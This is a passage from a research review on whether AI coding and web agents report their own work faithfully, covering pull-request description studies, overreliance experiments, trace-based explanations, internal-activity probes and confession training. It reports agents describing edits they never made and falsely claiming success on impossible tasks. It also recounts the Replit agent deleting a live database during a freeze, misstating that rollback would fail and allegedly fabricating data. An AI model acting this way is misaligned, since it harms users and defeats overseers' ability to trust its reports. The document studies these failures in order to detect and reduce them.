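Studies of pull requests use different data and mostly reach more favorable results. An agent that opens a pull request also writes a description of it, which reviewers read before deciding whether to accept the changes. Three studies compared these descriptions with the changes using AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents.

Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found a serious mismatch between description and code in 406 of 23,247 pull requests (1.7%). The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. They used an automatic score based on whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the file types it mentions were changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. The score detected only 54.8% of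 the mismatches in a sample labeled by people, so the true rate is probably higher.

The researchers also sorted 432 mismatched descriptions by hand, including milder cases. In 45.4% of them, the agent described changes it had not made. In 22.0%, it understated how much it had changed, which could lead a reviewer to miss something.

Reviewers accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with a serious mismatch and 80.0% of the others. Copilot accounts for much of this gap. It wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched requests, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of those. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Some of the mismatched descriptions may be placeholders for work that the agent never finished, and reviewers may have rejected those requests because the work was incomplete rather than because the description was wrong.

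The other two studies compared agents with people. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, used language models to score how similar in meaning each description was to the changed code. On one score, descriptions of 24,014 accepted pull requests by agents averaged 0.936, and those of 5,081 by people averaged 0.929. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, found that agents described individual changes slightly better than people did, with median scores of 0.72 and 0.68. People did slightly better at summarizing whole pull requests, at 0.88 against 0.86. This last score compares a description with the shorter messages attached to each change, not with the code, and those messages may contain the same errors.

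Similarity scores are a weak test of truth. "This fixes the upload error" and "this does not fix the upload error" would probably get similar scores because they are about the same topic. The changed code also can't show whether the agent ran the tests or delivered its work to the right place. In both of Yang and colleagues' cases above, the agent could have described its edits perfectly and still misled the user about the result. The two sets of findings are consistent if agents usually describe their edits well but are less reliable about what those edits achieved.

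### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database and then made false statements to him. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and the agent deleted it during a freeze that was supposed to prevent any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

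Lemkin's own posts and screenshots are the main source for what the agent told him. When questioned, the agent admitted running commands without permission, said it had panicked when its queries came back empty, and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which restores an earlier version of a project, would not work. But Lemkin recovered the data, and The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes. SFist (2025) also reports Lemkin's allegation that the agent had tried to cover up the incident by fabricating reports and user data.

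Some of the agent's answers are easier to check than others. Masad confirmed that the agent had deleted the data. No evidence supports its explanation that it panicked, which is what a person might say after such a mistake. Its statement about the rollback, which mattered most for what Lemkin did next, was wrong.

Unlike most of the errors in Yang and colleagues' cases, this one made the situation look worse than it was. A user who believed the agent might have given up on recoverable data. The agent's confession to a serious mistake was not evidence that the rest of its account was right, though users may be especially inclined to trust an agent that has just confessed.

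Lemkin later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent's account if he had known then what he had since learned. Masad announced that Replit would keep test and live databases separate, improve its rollback systems and add a planning-only mode for the agent. These measures limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't check what it tells the user afterwards.

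## What explanations do to the people who read them

A false work report does little harm if the user checks it before acting on it. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in more than a third of the reports they examined, so the harm depends largely on how carefully people read them. Researchers were studying this before AI agents existed. In a typical experiment, people work on a task while a system suggests answers, with or without explanations, and the researchers record which suggestions they accept.

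### Measuring overreliance

Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behavior, not a feeling. A user who distrusts an agent but accepts its answer to save time has still relied on it, so asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for counting the answers they accept.

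Researchers measure how often people agree with the system when it is right and when it is wrong. They need both numbers because a person who rejected every suggestion would never overrely on the system but would also reject every correct answer.

Suppose Ana answers 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a chatbot that gets 50 right and 50 wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 35 of the right answers and 30 of the wrong ones. She scores 55, because she accepted 35 right answers and rejected 20 wrong ones. With explanations, she accepts 40 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones. She gains five questions and loses five, so her score is still 55, but her overreliance (the share of wrong answers she accepts) has risen from 60% to 70%.

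For yes-or-no questions in general,

$$\text{accuracy}=q\,a_{\text{right}}+(1-q)(1-a_{\text{wrong}})$$

where $q$ is the share of questions the system gets right, and $a_{\text{right}}$ and $a_{\text{wrong}}$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the person accepts. If the chatbot were right on 80 questions instead of 50, the same change in Ana's behavior would raise her accuracy from 64% to 70%. She would be no better at spotting mistakes. She would just agree more often with a system that is usually right, and an experiment that measured only accuracy would count the explanations as a success.

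### Early experiments with explanations

Several studies had concluded that explanations help people make better decisions, but Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) found in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in those studies was more accurate than the people. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but they would have been right 87% of the time if they had always agreed with the AI.

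Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in a review or a short argument for an answer to a logic question.

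On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation of the answer. Explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, they made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as in Ana's case. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot those mistakes unaided and learned to rely on the AI less.

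Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) tested ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. They analyzed data from 199 people who looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recommended replacements and listed the ingredients it had recognized. When it was wrong, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrates. On a plate of chicken, rice and beans, for example, it might miss the rice and suggest replacing the beans.

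When people saw a wrong AI suggestion with an ordinary explanation, they followed it in 64% of their choices and chose correctly in only 8%. Without any AI, people chose the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions. People could have seen the mistake, because the rice was in the photo but not on the list. But they had to look for something missing, and omissions in an agent's report are hard to spot for the same reason.

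Other participants had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These designs, which the researchers call cognitive forcing, reduced agreement with wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. But people still answered only 27% of those questions correctly, compared with 49% on their own. The designs people liked and trusted most also tended to be the ones where they did worst on wrong suggestions, so companies have little commercial reason to adopt cognitive forcing.

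In this experiment, the AI's suggestion always came with an explanation, so the 64% doesn't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the suggestion.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured the effect of a language model's explanations separately. They recruited US adults online and analyzed answers from 308 of them. Each person answered eight two-choice factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, they saw one response from "Theta", which the researchers introduced as a prototype AI system. The researchers had prepared the responses in advance with the commercial products ChatGPT and Perplexity.

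Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included links to three sources. Each participant saw all eight combinations of accuracy, explanation and sources, in random order and on randomly assigned questions. They could open the links, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

The table gives the share of Theta's answers that participants agreed with. The last column averages their accuracy over its right and wrong answers.

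| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without sources, explanations raised agreement with Theta's answers by 11 percentage points when the answers were right and by 4.6 points when they were wrong. In the researchers' statistical model, an explanation multiplied the odds of agreeing with a right answer by about 1.8. With sources, explanations raised agreement by 6.5 points for right answers and 8.7 points for wrong ones.

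Explanations also made people more confident in the answers, even wrong ones, for which average confidence rose from 4.92 to 5.47 on a seven-point scale. Without an explanation or sources, participants wanted to ask a follow-up question about 65% of the wrong answers, but with an explanation this fell to 28%. A user who stops questioning an agent at that point may never learn what it left out.

Sources had a more useful effect. On their own, they raised agreement with right answers by about six points and lowered agreement with wrong answers by ten. Participants who opened at least one source for a wrong answer got the question right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open any. The participants who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a source.

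Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, a share of roughly half. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not plant the contradictions, and people may have found the questions where they appeared easier for other reasons.

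The percentages are poor estimates for everyday use. Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants answered correctly, so the wrong answers often looked more plausible than the right ones. As a result, participants who saw neither an explanation nor sources agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Theta was also much less accurate than a good chatbot. The sources were genuine and mostly accurate, and broken or irrelevant links would presumably help much less.

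The value of adding an explanation to sources depends on how often the system is right. If participants kept accepting right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, adding explanations would improve their accuracy once Theta was right more than about 57% of the time. Current models answer most factual questions correctly, so explanations could raise people's average accuracy while making them worse at catching the models' mistakes.

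### When checking is cheap

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found conditions in which explanations do help people catch mistakes. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain, so an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking much easier.

They don't put this as a formula, but a simple version would be that a person checks when

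$$pL>c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer is wrong, $L$ is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and $c$ is the cost of checking. Take the traveler whose agent bought a flight for €142. If she thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that it missed a fare €13 cheaper, checking is worth about €1.30 to her. She might not search the travel site again for that, but she might glance at a saved list of fares sorted by price. "I chose the cheapest direct flight" doesn't make checking any cheaper.

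The researchers tested this idea in five maze experiments with 731 people in total. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested one, usually with 80% accuracy. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the path always went through a wall.

On small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no reliable difference to overreliance. On the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced overreliance. Solving a maze that large alone is hard, but checking whether the highlighted path crosses a wall is fairly easy.

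Written directions, such as "left, up, right", were no better than no explanation. They described the same path, but people had to trace it themselves. In another version, the researchers colored the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong answer. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that people rarely follow advice they can plainly see is wrong. Paying people 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze also reduced overreliance, as the cost-benefit account predicts.

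This account fits much of what Kim and colleagues found. When an explanation gives Brazil both half and more than two thirds of the continent's population, the reader can see the mistake without looking anything up. The other explanations for wrong answers contained no such contradiction, so a reader had to know the facts or open a source to find the mistake.

The mazes were unusually favorable to explanations, because every explanation of a wrong answer exposed the mistake. An agent's explanation can leave its mistake hidden. If an agent buys the first flight on the page and writes that it chose the cheapest, the user can see nothing that contradicts this unfaithful explanation.

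### A fact-checking study that found no increase

A more recent experiment seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' results. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as one that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. A language model judged each claim true or false and gave a percentage for its certainty. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and the rest saw neither. Everyone could open two documents the model had used as evidence, and then had to choose between using the model's verdict and doing more research.

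| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% |
| Of the model's certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% |

People used correct verdicts about twice as often as incorrect ones, and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations do not necessarily lead to overreliance when people have the evidence at hand.

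That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it because it had no group without evidence. Participants who saw explanations of the verdict used both right and wrong verdicts slightly more often, by three or four points, which is the pattern in the earlier studies. With only about 70 people per group, the experiment could detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one, so this difference may be chance or a real effect. Participants could also opt for more research, which makes it easier to turn down a doubtful verdict, while Kim and colleagues' participants had to commit to an answer.

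The placement of the evidence probably mattered as well. Kim and colleagues linked to sources on other websites, and participants opened at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where they could. Warren and colleagues put the documents in the task window, and 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. But explanations seemed to make people less thorough. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 57% of those given explanations of the verdict and 55% of those given explanations of certainty. An explanation can save readers time by summarizing the evidence, but they then depend on the summary being right.

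Sun co-wrote the paper on this experiment and reprints it word for word in a thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), so the thesis is not a second study with the same result.

### Does it matter whether the explanation is faithful?

These experiments mostly varied whether people saw an explanation and whether the answer was right. They did not test whether it matters that an explanation describes how the system reached its answer. Kim and colleagues say they make no assumption about whether explanations do this. To get explanations for wrong answers, they asked ChatGPT why the wrong answer was correct, so the text justified an answer the researchers had chosen rather than describing how a model had reached one.

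Users may not make that distinction. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and nine thought its responses explained, at least somewhat faithfully, how it had reached its answers. Some were convinced by step-by-step working and others by the presence of sources.

Part of Bansal and colleagues' experiment comes close to a test of faithfulness, although they designed it to compare the quality of explanations. Some participants saw reviews in which a program had highlighted the words that seemed to have influenced the AI, while others saw reviews in which one of the researchers had highlighted a convincing phrase, regardless of how the AI worked. The two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and participants preferred the researcher's highlights.

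A few studies have varied faithfulness more directly, but they mainly measured trust. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared explanations that matched a classifier's behavior with low-fidelity ones, some of them random. For a classifier with 76% accuracy, only the low-fidelity explanations significantly reduced trust. But these explanations were also nonsensical, so people may have reacted to how they looked without detecting that they were unfaithful. For a classifier with 97% accuracy, adding either kind of explanation reduced trust.

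*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) separated an explanation's faithfulness from its agreement with expert knowledge, in tasks that included medical images. Laypeople tended to trust explanations more when they were faithful, while experts tended to trust them more when they matched what the experts already knew. If that holds more widely, a doctor might trust an unfaithful explanation because it is medically sound, and distrust a faithful one because it shows that the model used an odd clue.

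The evidence on language models is thinner. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (2024), people reported trusting a model's explanations less when it had been told to lie about its reasoning, but the researchers acknowledge that they could not verify that its ordinary explanations were faithful. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) had 1,192 people rate news headlines before and after reading explanations from GPT-3, some of which argued that true headlines were false or false ones true. That experiment varied whether the explanations were true about the world, but an explanation can contain only true facts about a headline without revealing why the model judged it as it did.

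None of these experiments measured whether people accept fewer wrong answers when the explanation is faithful than when it is unfaithful but equally convincing. Researchers could test this by adapting the studies with planted hints. They could collect wrong answers that a model gave because of a leaked answer key, then show some people an explanation that mentions the key and others an equally fluent one that omits it. If the first group rejected more of the wrong answers, faithful explanations would have protected them. I expect a large difference for something as blatant as a leaked key and a smaller one for a flight's position on a page, because many users wouldn't know how the position should affect their trust in the answer.

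### People who oversee agents

Agents make checking harder because the user has to judge a series of actions rather than one answer. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. The developers set limits in advance, planned work with the agent, watched it run and reviewed the results. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, they relied on spot checks and rules of thumb instead of reviewing everything.

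People can watch an agent live and still miss what it does. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. The screen showed the agent's written plan on one side and its live actions on the other. Eight participants described switching back and forth, and they often missed actions. One could only guess why the agent had made a choice: "I assume (it's) the cheapest one...correct?" In a preliminary study of 12 people's everyday AI use, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people could describe paying less attention but might not notice it as it happened.

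*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check an agent's work afterwards. Its three studies each involved 12 employees at a large technology company and used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser. The agent's trace combines summaries, screenshots and descriptions of its actions.

In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed. In another task, a participant ordered a pizza with two extras. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed all three items as in the cart, but the cart contained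 only two.

The second study tested shorter displays of finished work. One display was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognized 9 of 23 wrong answers with the flowchart and 15 of 23 with the list. The displays were used for different tasks, so this comparison is only suggestive, but the participants' comments help explain the difference. Several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps looked reasonable, and one wrote that the process was similar to what they would have done. A sensible plan is weak evidence that the agent carried it out correctly, and an outline of the steps leaves out the details where the agent went wrong.

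For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full trace. Clicking on a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot, and a check mark, question mark or cross showed whether the agent had met it. Participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the original one. Two answers in each set were wrong.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
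| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when participants caught a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when participants missed a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was small, from 35 correct judgments out of 48 to 37. The published averages imply that participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the two extra correct judgments came from no longer rejecting right answers, not from catching more mistakes.

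With so few participants, the overall rise in confidence could be due to chance. The rise was larger among people who had accepted a wrong answer, who were more confident in it with the interface meant to help them find mistakes, although the data only just rule out no effect. This larger rise had a Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference in units of its typical spread, of 0.85, compared with 0.18 for accuracy.

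The check marks may be part of the reason. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so a requirement got a green check mark even if the trace wrongly showed that the agent had met it. A user who skimmed the list would then see a completed check where the agent had made a mistake. One participant doubted the marks, saying the system seemed "100% confident" every time.

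## Explanations built from the execution trace

The check marks in the last experiment repeated the agent's own account of its work, so they were wrong whenever the agent was. Vineis and colleagues instead use software that reads the execution trace after the agent has finished, works out which parts of the request the trace supports, and writes the user's explanation from the result.

### From a log to an explanation

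The software first converts the trace into a standard list of steps and tags each entry by type, such as a tool's output, an error or the agent's own notes. A language model then splits the user's request into requirements small enough to check one at a time.

For every step, a language model records whether the agent acted as if it had met each requirement, inferring this from what the agent did next. For example, an agent that stops looking for a price and moves on is apparently acting as if it has found it. The model also records what evidence the trace holds about each requirement at that step, and keeps the agent's own notes and inputs separate from what tools and websites returned.

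The model must cite an entry in the trace for everything it marks as met. Ordinary software, with no language model involved, discards citations that point to the wrong kind of entry or to nothing. It then gives each requirement a label by a fixed rule:

| Did the agent act as if it had met the requirement? | Evidence from the agent | Evidence from outside | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Fully grounded |
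| Yes | Yes | No | Self grounded |
| Yes | No | Yes | Externally grounded |
| No | No | No | Genuine gap |
| Yes | No | No | Ungrounded |
| No | Yes | No | Missed internal evidence |
| No | No | Yes | Missed external evidence |
| No | Yes | Yes | Missed recognition |

The last four labels mark mismatches between behavior and evidence. "Ungrounded" matters most to a user because it means the agent treated something as settled without support. The three "missed" labels mean the agent overlooked something it already had, which mostly wastes time.

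Finally, a language model puts the result into words. It receives the labeled report instead of the raw trace, with instructions to mention only what the report contains.

### The labels on a short trace

Suppose a user asks an agent for the cheapest direct flight from Lisbon to Copenhagen on a certain Friday. The user wants to know the fare, the arrival time and whether the fare includes a cabin bag. The agent takes three steps:

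1. It searches a travel site, which returns six direct flights with fares and arrival times. The cheapest costs €142 and lands at 15:40.
2. It opens the airline's page for that flight to look up the arrival time and the baggage rules. The page doesn't load.
3. It answers that the flight costs €142, lands at 15:40 and includes a cabin bag.

| Requirement | Label after step 1 | Label after step 2 |
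|---|---|---|
| Fare | Externally grounded | Externally grounded |
| Arrival time | Missed external evidence | Externally grounded |
| Cabin bag | Genuine gap | Ungrounded |

After the first step, the agent searched for an arrival time that was already on the list. It also had no information about the bag, so it was right to look for some. Its error with the bag came later, when it answered without having found any. An explanation written from these labels might read: "The fare and arrival time come from the travel site. The agent said the fare includes a cabin bag, but the page it opened to check did not load, and nothing else in the log supports that claim."

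Under these labels, an agent could make an unsupported claim count as supported by writing it down first. If the agent had written "this airline includes a cabin bag" in its notes before answering, the label would be "self grounded", which Vineis and colleagues don't count as a mismatch. The label still shows that the only evidence came from the agent, but a user would learn this only if the final explanation mentioned it.

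### How much better are these explanations?

Vineis and colleagues ran the software on 548 traces of agents answering questions from two collections, GAIA and HotpotQA. For comparison, they asked the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to fill in the labeled report in one go and, separately, to explain the raw trace directly. Human annotators built reference reports for 32 of the traces.

The score for a report is the share of the reference's requirements, counted at every step, that the report got right:

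$$\text{fidelity}=\frac{\text{requirements that match the reference, over all steps}}{\text{requirements in the reference, over all steps}}$$

The software averaged 0.816, and the reports the model wrote in one go averaged 0.061. The difference is real, but strict scoring makes it look larger. A requirement counts as matched only if the report has the right behavior, evidence, citation and label for that step, so one mistake loses the whole point. Suppose each requirement has five details to get right and the mistakes are independent. A method that gets 96% of the details right would score $0.96^5\approx0.82$, and one that gets 57% right would score $0.57^5\approx0.06$. The model's reports could have been right about more than half the details, even though 74% of the reports scored zero. The software also has an advantage on the labels, which follow automatically once the other details are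 right.

People also rated the finished explanations. The table gives the share of positive ratings, with partial agreement counted as positive for faithfulness.

| Source of the explanation | Faithful to the trace | Contains the essential information | Good overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full method | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| The same writing step, given the model's one-go report | 87% | 48% | 55% |
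| The model, directly from the trace | 54% | 73% | 31% |

People rejected 12 of the 26 directly written explanations (46%) outright as unfaithful, although they thought most of the 26 covered the essentials. The middle row shows how much the checked report contributes. That version used the same writing step as the full method, so the drop in quality came from the report the explanations were based on.

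The researchers also had another language model judge the explanations, and it rated the directly written ones much higher than people did. Of the 23 that both judged, people rated 22% as good overall and the model rated 83% as good. The model approved 15 of the 18 that people had rejected. A company that relied on such a judge would probably conclude that its agent's explanations were fine.

The judge assessed faithfulness better when it could compare an explanation with the software's labeled report. With the report, it caught 14 of the 16 explanations that people considered unfaithful, but the published rates imply that it also rejected about 20 that people had accepted.

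Some of the software's advantage may come from the choice of model. Direct explanation failed completely on 99 of the 548 traces, even after 20 attempts, partly because long traces exceeded the limit of the researchers' free Gemini plan. Flash-Lite is a small model, and Yang and colleagues found with FaithDetector that a stronger one can do much better at comparing claims with a log.

The software's score also depends on the quality of the trace. The software scored 0.904 and 0.842 on traces from the two agents the researchers built, but 0.644 on public traces from someone else's agent, which mostly recorded the agent's reasoning rather than its tool calls. All the tasks were question answering, and the study did not test whether these explanations help users make better decisions.

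### What a log cannot establish

The label "externally grounded" means only that the agent had access to the travel site's prices. Neither the label nor the log shows whether the agent chose by price or by position on the page.

Sometimes the log is not enough to determine even what happened. In Yang and colleagues' study, 56 of the 395 claims that users had challenged remained unresolved because the records did not show the state of the work.

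Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that nobody can tell a cause from a coincidence by reading a finished transcript. To support a claim that an agent acted "because of" something, they would restore the agent to the same point in its task, change only that thing, and let the agent continue.

An agent restored from a snapshot may not behave as it did in the original run, even if nothing has been edited. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots at 24 points in a simulated task, in which a fixed script replaced the language model and one tool failed at random. Copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they departed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when the tool failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when it failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the stream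 of random numbers that determined when the tool failed. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original. Unless investigators also rerun the restored agent without any edits, they could easily mistake a difference caused by the restoration for the effect of an edit.

Reading a log is still a good way to find out what to test. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) gave 13 models the full logs of 62 failed office tasks and asked each for one replacement action. They then restored the task to the point where the original action occurred, made the replacement and let the original agent continue. Suggestions from the best model raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points more than replaying the agent's own action did. For five of the failures, no model's suggestion worked. A successful repair doesn't prove that the replaced action caused the failure, since a later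 action can make up for an earlier mistake.

A rerun can miss a cause, too. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, gives a simple example in which an outcome depends on a lookup $a$ and a later action $b$, each 0 or 1:

$$y=\tfrac12 a+\tfrac12 b$$

The later action copies the lookup nine times out of ten and otherwise does the opposite. In a run where it does the opposite, $y$ is ½ whatever the lookup returns. An investigator who changes the lookup in such a run and replays everything else with the same random numbers will see no effect, because the lookup influences the outcome by two routes whose effects cancel. Mahale concludes that a useful record must include the random draws so that an investigator can recognize such cases.

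Companies in the EU may have to explain decisions before they have to keep records of this kind. Mahale points out that the postponement of the AI Act's high-risk rules covers its logging duties but not the right to an explanation in Article 86.

### Testing an explanation by running the model

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) run such tests while an explanation is being written. In their method, FAX, a language model drafts an explanation of another model's decision and splits the draft into separate claims. FAX then tests the doubtful claims by rerunning the other model on changed input.

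FAX explained the behavior of small programs trained to play Crafter, a simple game of gathering materials and fighting monsters, rather than language-model agents. Suppose a draft explanation says that a program made a stone pickaxe to gather iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game and check whether the program still makes the pickaxe. If it does, the test refutes the claim, and FAX deletes or rewrites it. If the result is unclear, FAX leaves the claim out or marks it as uncertain.

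The researchers scored each explanation by having an evaluator model use it to predict what the program would do in five altered game situations, then running the program to check. Over 41 questions, FAX's explanations led to correct predictions 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative. FAX scored 17% when the model didn't test its draft explanation, and 18% when it was asked to reflect on the draft instead. The untested explanations were just as fluent and relevant as the tested ones.

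The 46% depends on the evaluator. When the researchers scored the same FAX explanations again, they got 40%. Neither figure is the share of true statements in an explanation. The scoring may also favor FAX somewhat. FAX has already tested what the agent does without iron, so an explanation that includes "without iron, it still makes the pickaxe" gives the evaluator an easy prediction.

FAX showed no clear advantage on three well-known datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending. It scored 0.70, compared with 0.5 for guessing, but a language model with no access to the explained program scored 0.74. General knowledge of what predicts diabetes was enough to anticipate most of the program's behavior, as it was in Mayne and colleagues' tests of self-explanations. When the researchers removed each program's most important input and retrained the program, the language model's score fell, while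 FAX scored 0.71.

FAX used about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 for the same procedure without testing. Access would be the larger obstacle for a shopping agent, because FAX has to run the model repeatedly on inputs it can edit, such as a copy of the store.

### Monitoring internal activity for false reports

*MCAIR* addresses a narrower problem: an agent that is about to claim success on a task it hasn't completed. It leaves the model's weights alone, unlike OpenAI's training of models to confess their shortcuts, and adds a small classifier, called a probe, that reads the model's internal activity:

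$$\text{risk}=\sigma(w^{\top}z+b)$$

Here $z$ combines the activity at the first step, over the last few steps and at the current step. The researchers learn $w$ and $b$ from labeled examples, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. When the risk exceeds 0.5, the software interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether it obtained the evidence it needs. It does the same before the agent's final report reaches the user.

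The researchers trained and tested probes for three open-weight models on 3,210 runs. These included attempts at the impossible tasks from Guo and colleagues, such as summarizing a document that doesn't exist, and at similar tasks that the agents could complete. The probes caught 83% to 88% of the false reports, and 73% to 78% of the reports they flagged were false. They did better than two language models that read the trace, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, but much better judges are available now.

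These scores may overstate how well the probes detect dishonesty. The completed runs all came from tasks where the tools worked, so a probe could recognize many of them without detecting anything about honesty. It is harder to distinguish an agent that admits failure from one that hides it on the same impossible task, and the published scores combine this comparison with the easier one.

The table gives the share of runs on impossible tasks that ended in a false report.

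| Instruction to the agent | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B with MCAIR | Gemma3-12B | Gemma3-12B with MCAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't give up | 80.9% | 19.7% | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Report any limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% | 37.7% | 14.0% |

On average, false reports fell from about 57% to 16% of runs. For Qwen3-8B, a single instruction to be honest achieved a good part of this reduction without any probe.

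Every task in this test was impossible, so an agent that always reported failure would have had a perfect score. The researchers did not measure how often MCAIR leads an agent to retract a true report of success, which is a serious gap because about a quarter of the alarms are false. They also did not compare MCAIR with asking the agent to check its evidence every time, regardless of the probe, so some of the improvement may come from the request to check, which needs no access to the model's internals.

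Running a probe takes less than a fifth of a millisecond per step. Most of the work is in building it, since each model needs its own probe and a set of labeled runs. Only someone with access to the model's internal activity can train or use one. A probe may also fail on unfamiliar work. When the researchers left web research out of the training data, the probe for Qwen3-8B ranked false reports above honest ones no better than chance. A small number of labeled examples from web research largely fixed this.

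Detecting a false report doesn't ensure that the agent will correct it. In one run, Qwen3-8B had to download a specific document about the Human Genome Project and write a note based on it. It couldn't find the document, so it saved a different one under the requested file name and used that. The probe repeatedly flagged a problem, but after two rounds of correction the agent still said it had successfully created the note. MCAIR returned this report to the user, although the risk score was still 0.89.

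A product could attach a warning to such reports, but the warning would sometimes appear on honest ones. In another run, the same model first reported that it had saved a summary of a document it had never obtained. After correction, it reported that it could not access the document and had saved no summary. The probe still gave this second, honest report a risk of 0.77.

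## Training models to admit what they did wrong

A probe such as MCAIR's checks for signs that an agent is about to make a false report. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) describes training a model to correct such reports itself. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, including implied ones, and assesses whether it followed each one. It also notes any ambiguities and difficult judgment calls.

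### Two separate rewards

During training, the reward for the answer depends on qualities such as correctness, style and helpfulness. A separate reward model scores the confession only on how complete and accurate it is, and this score never changes the reward for the answer.

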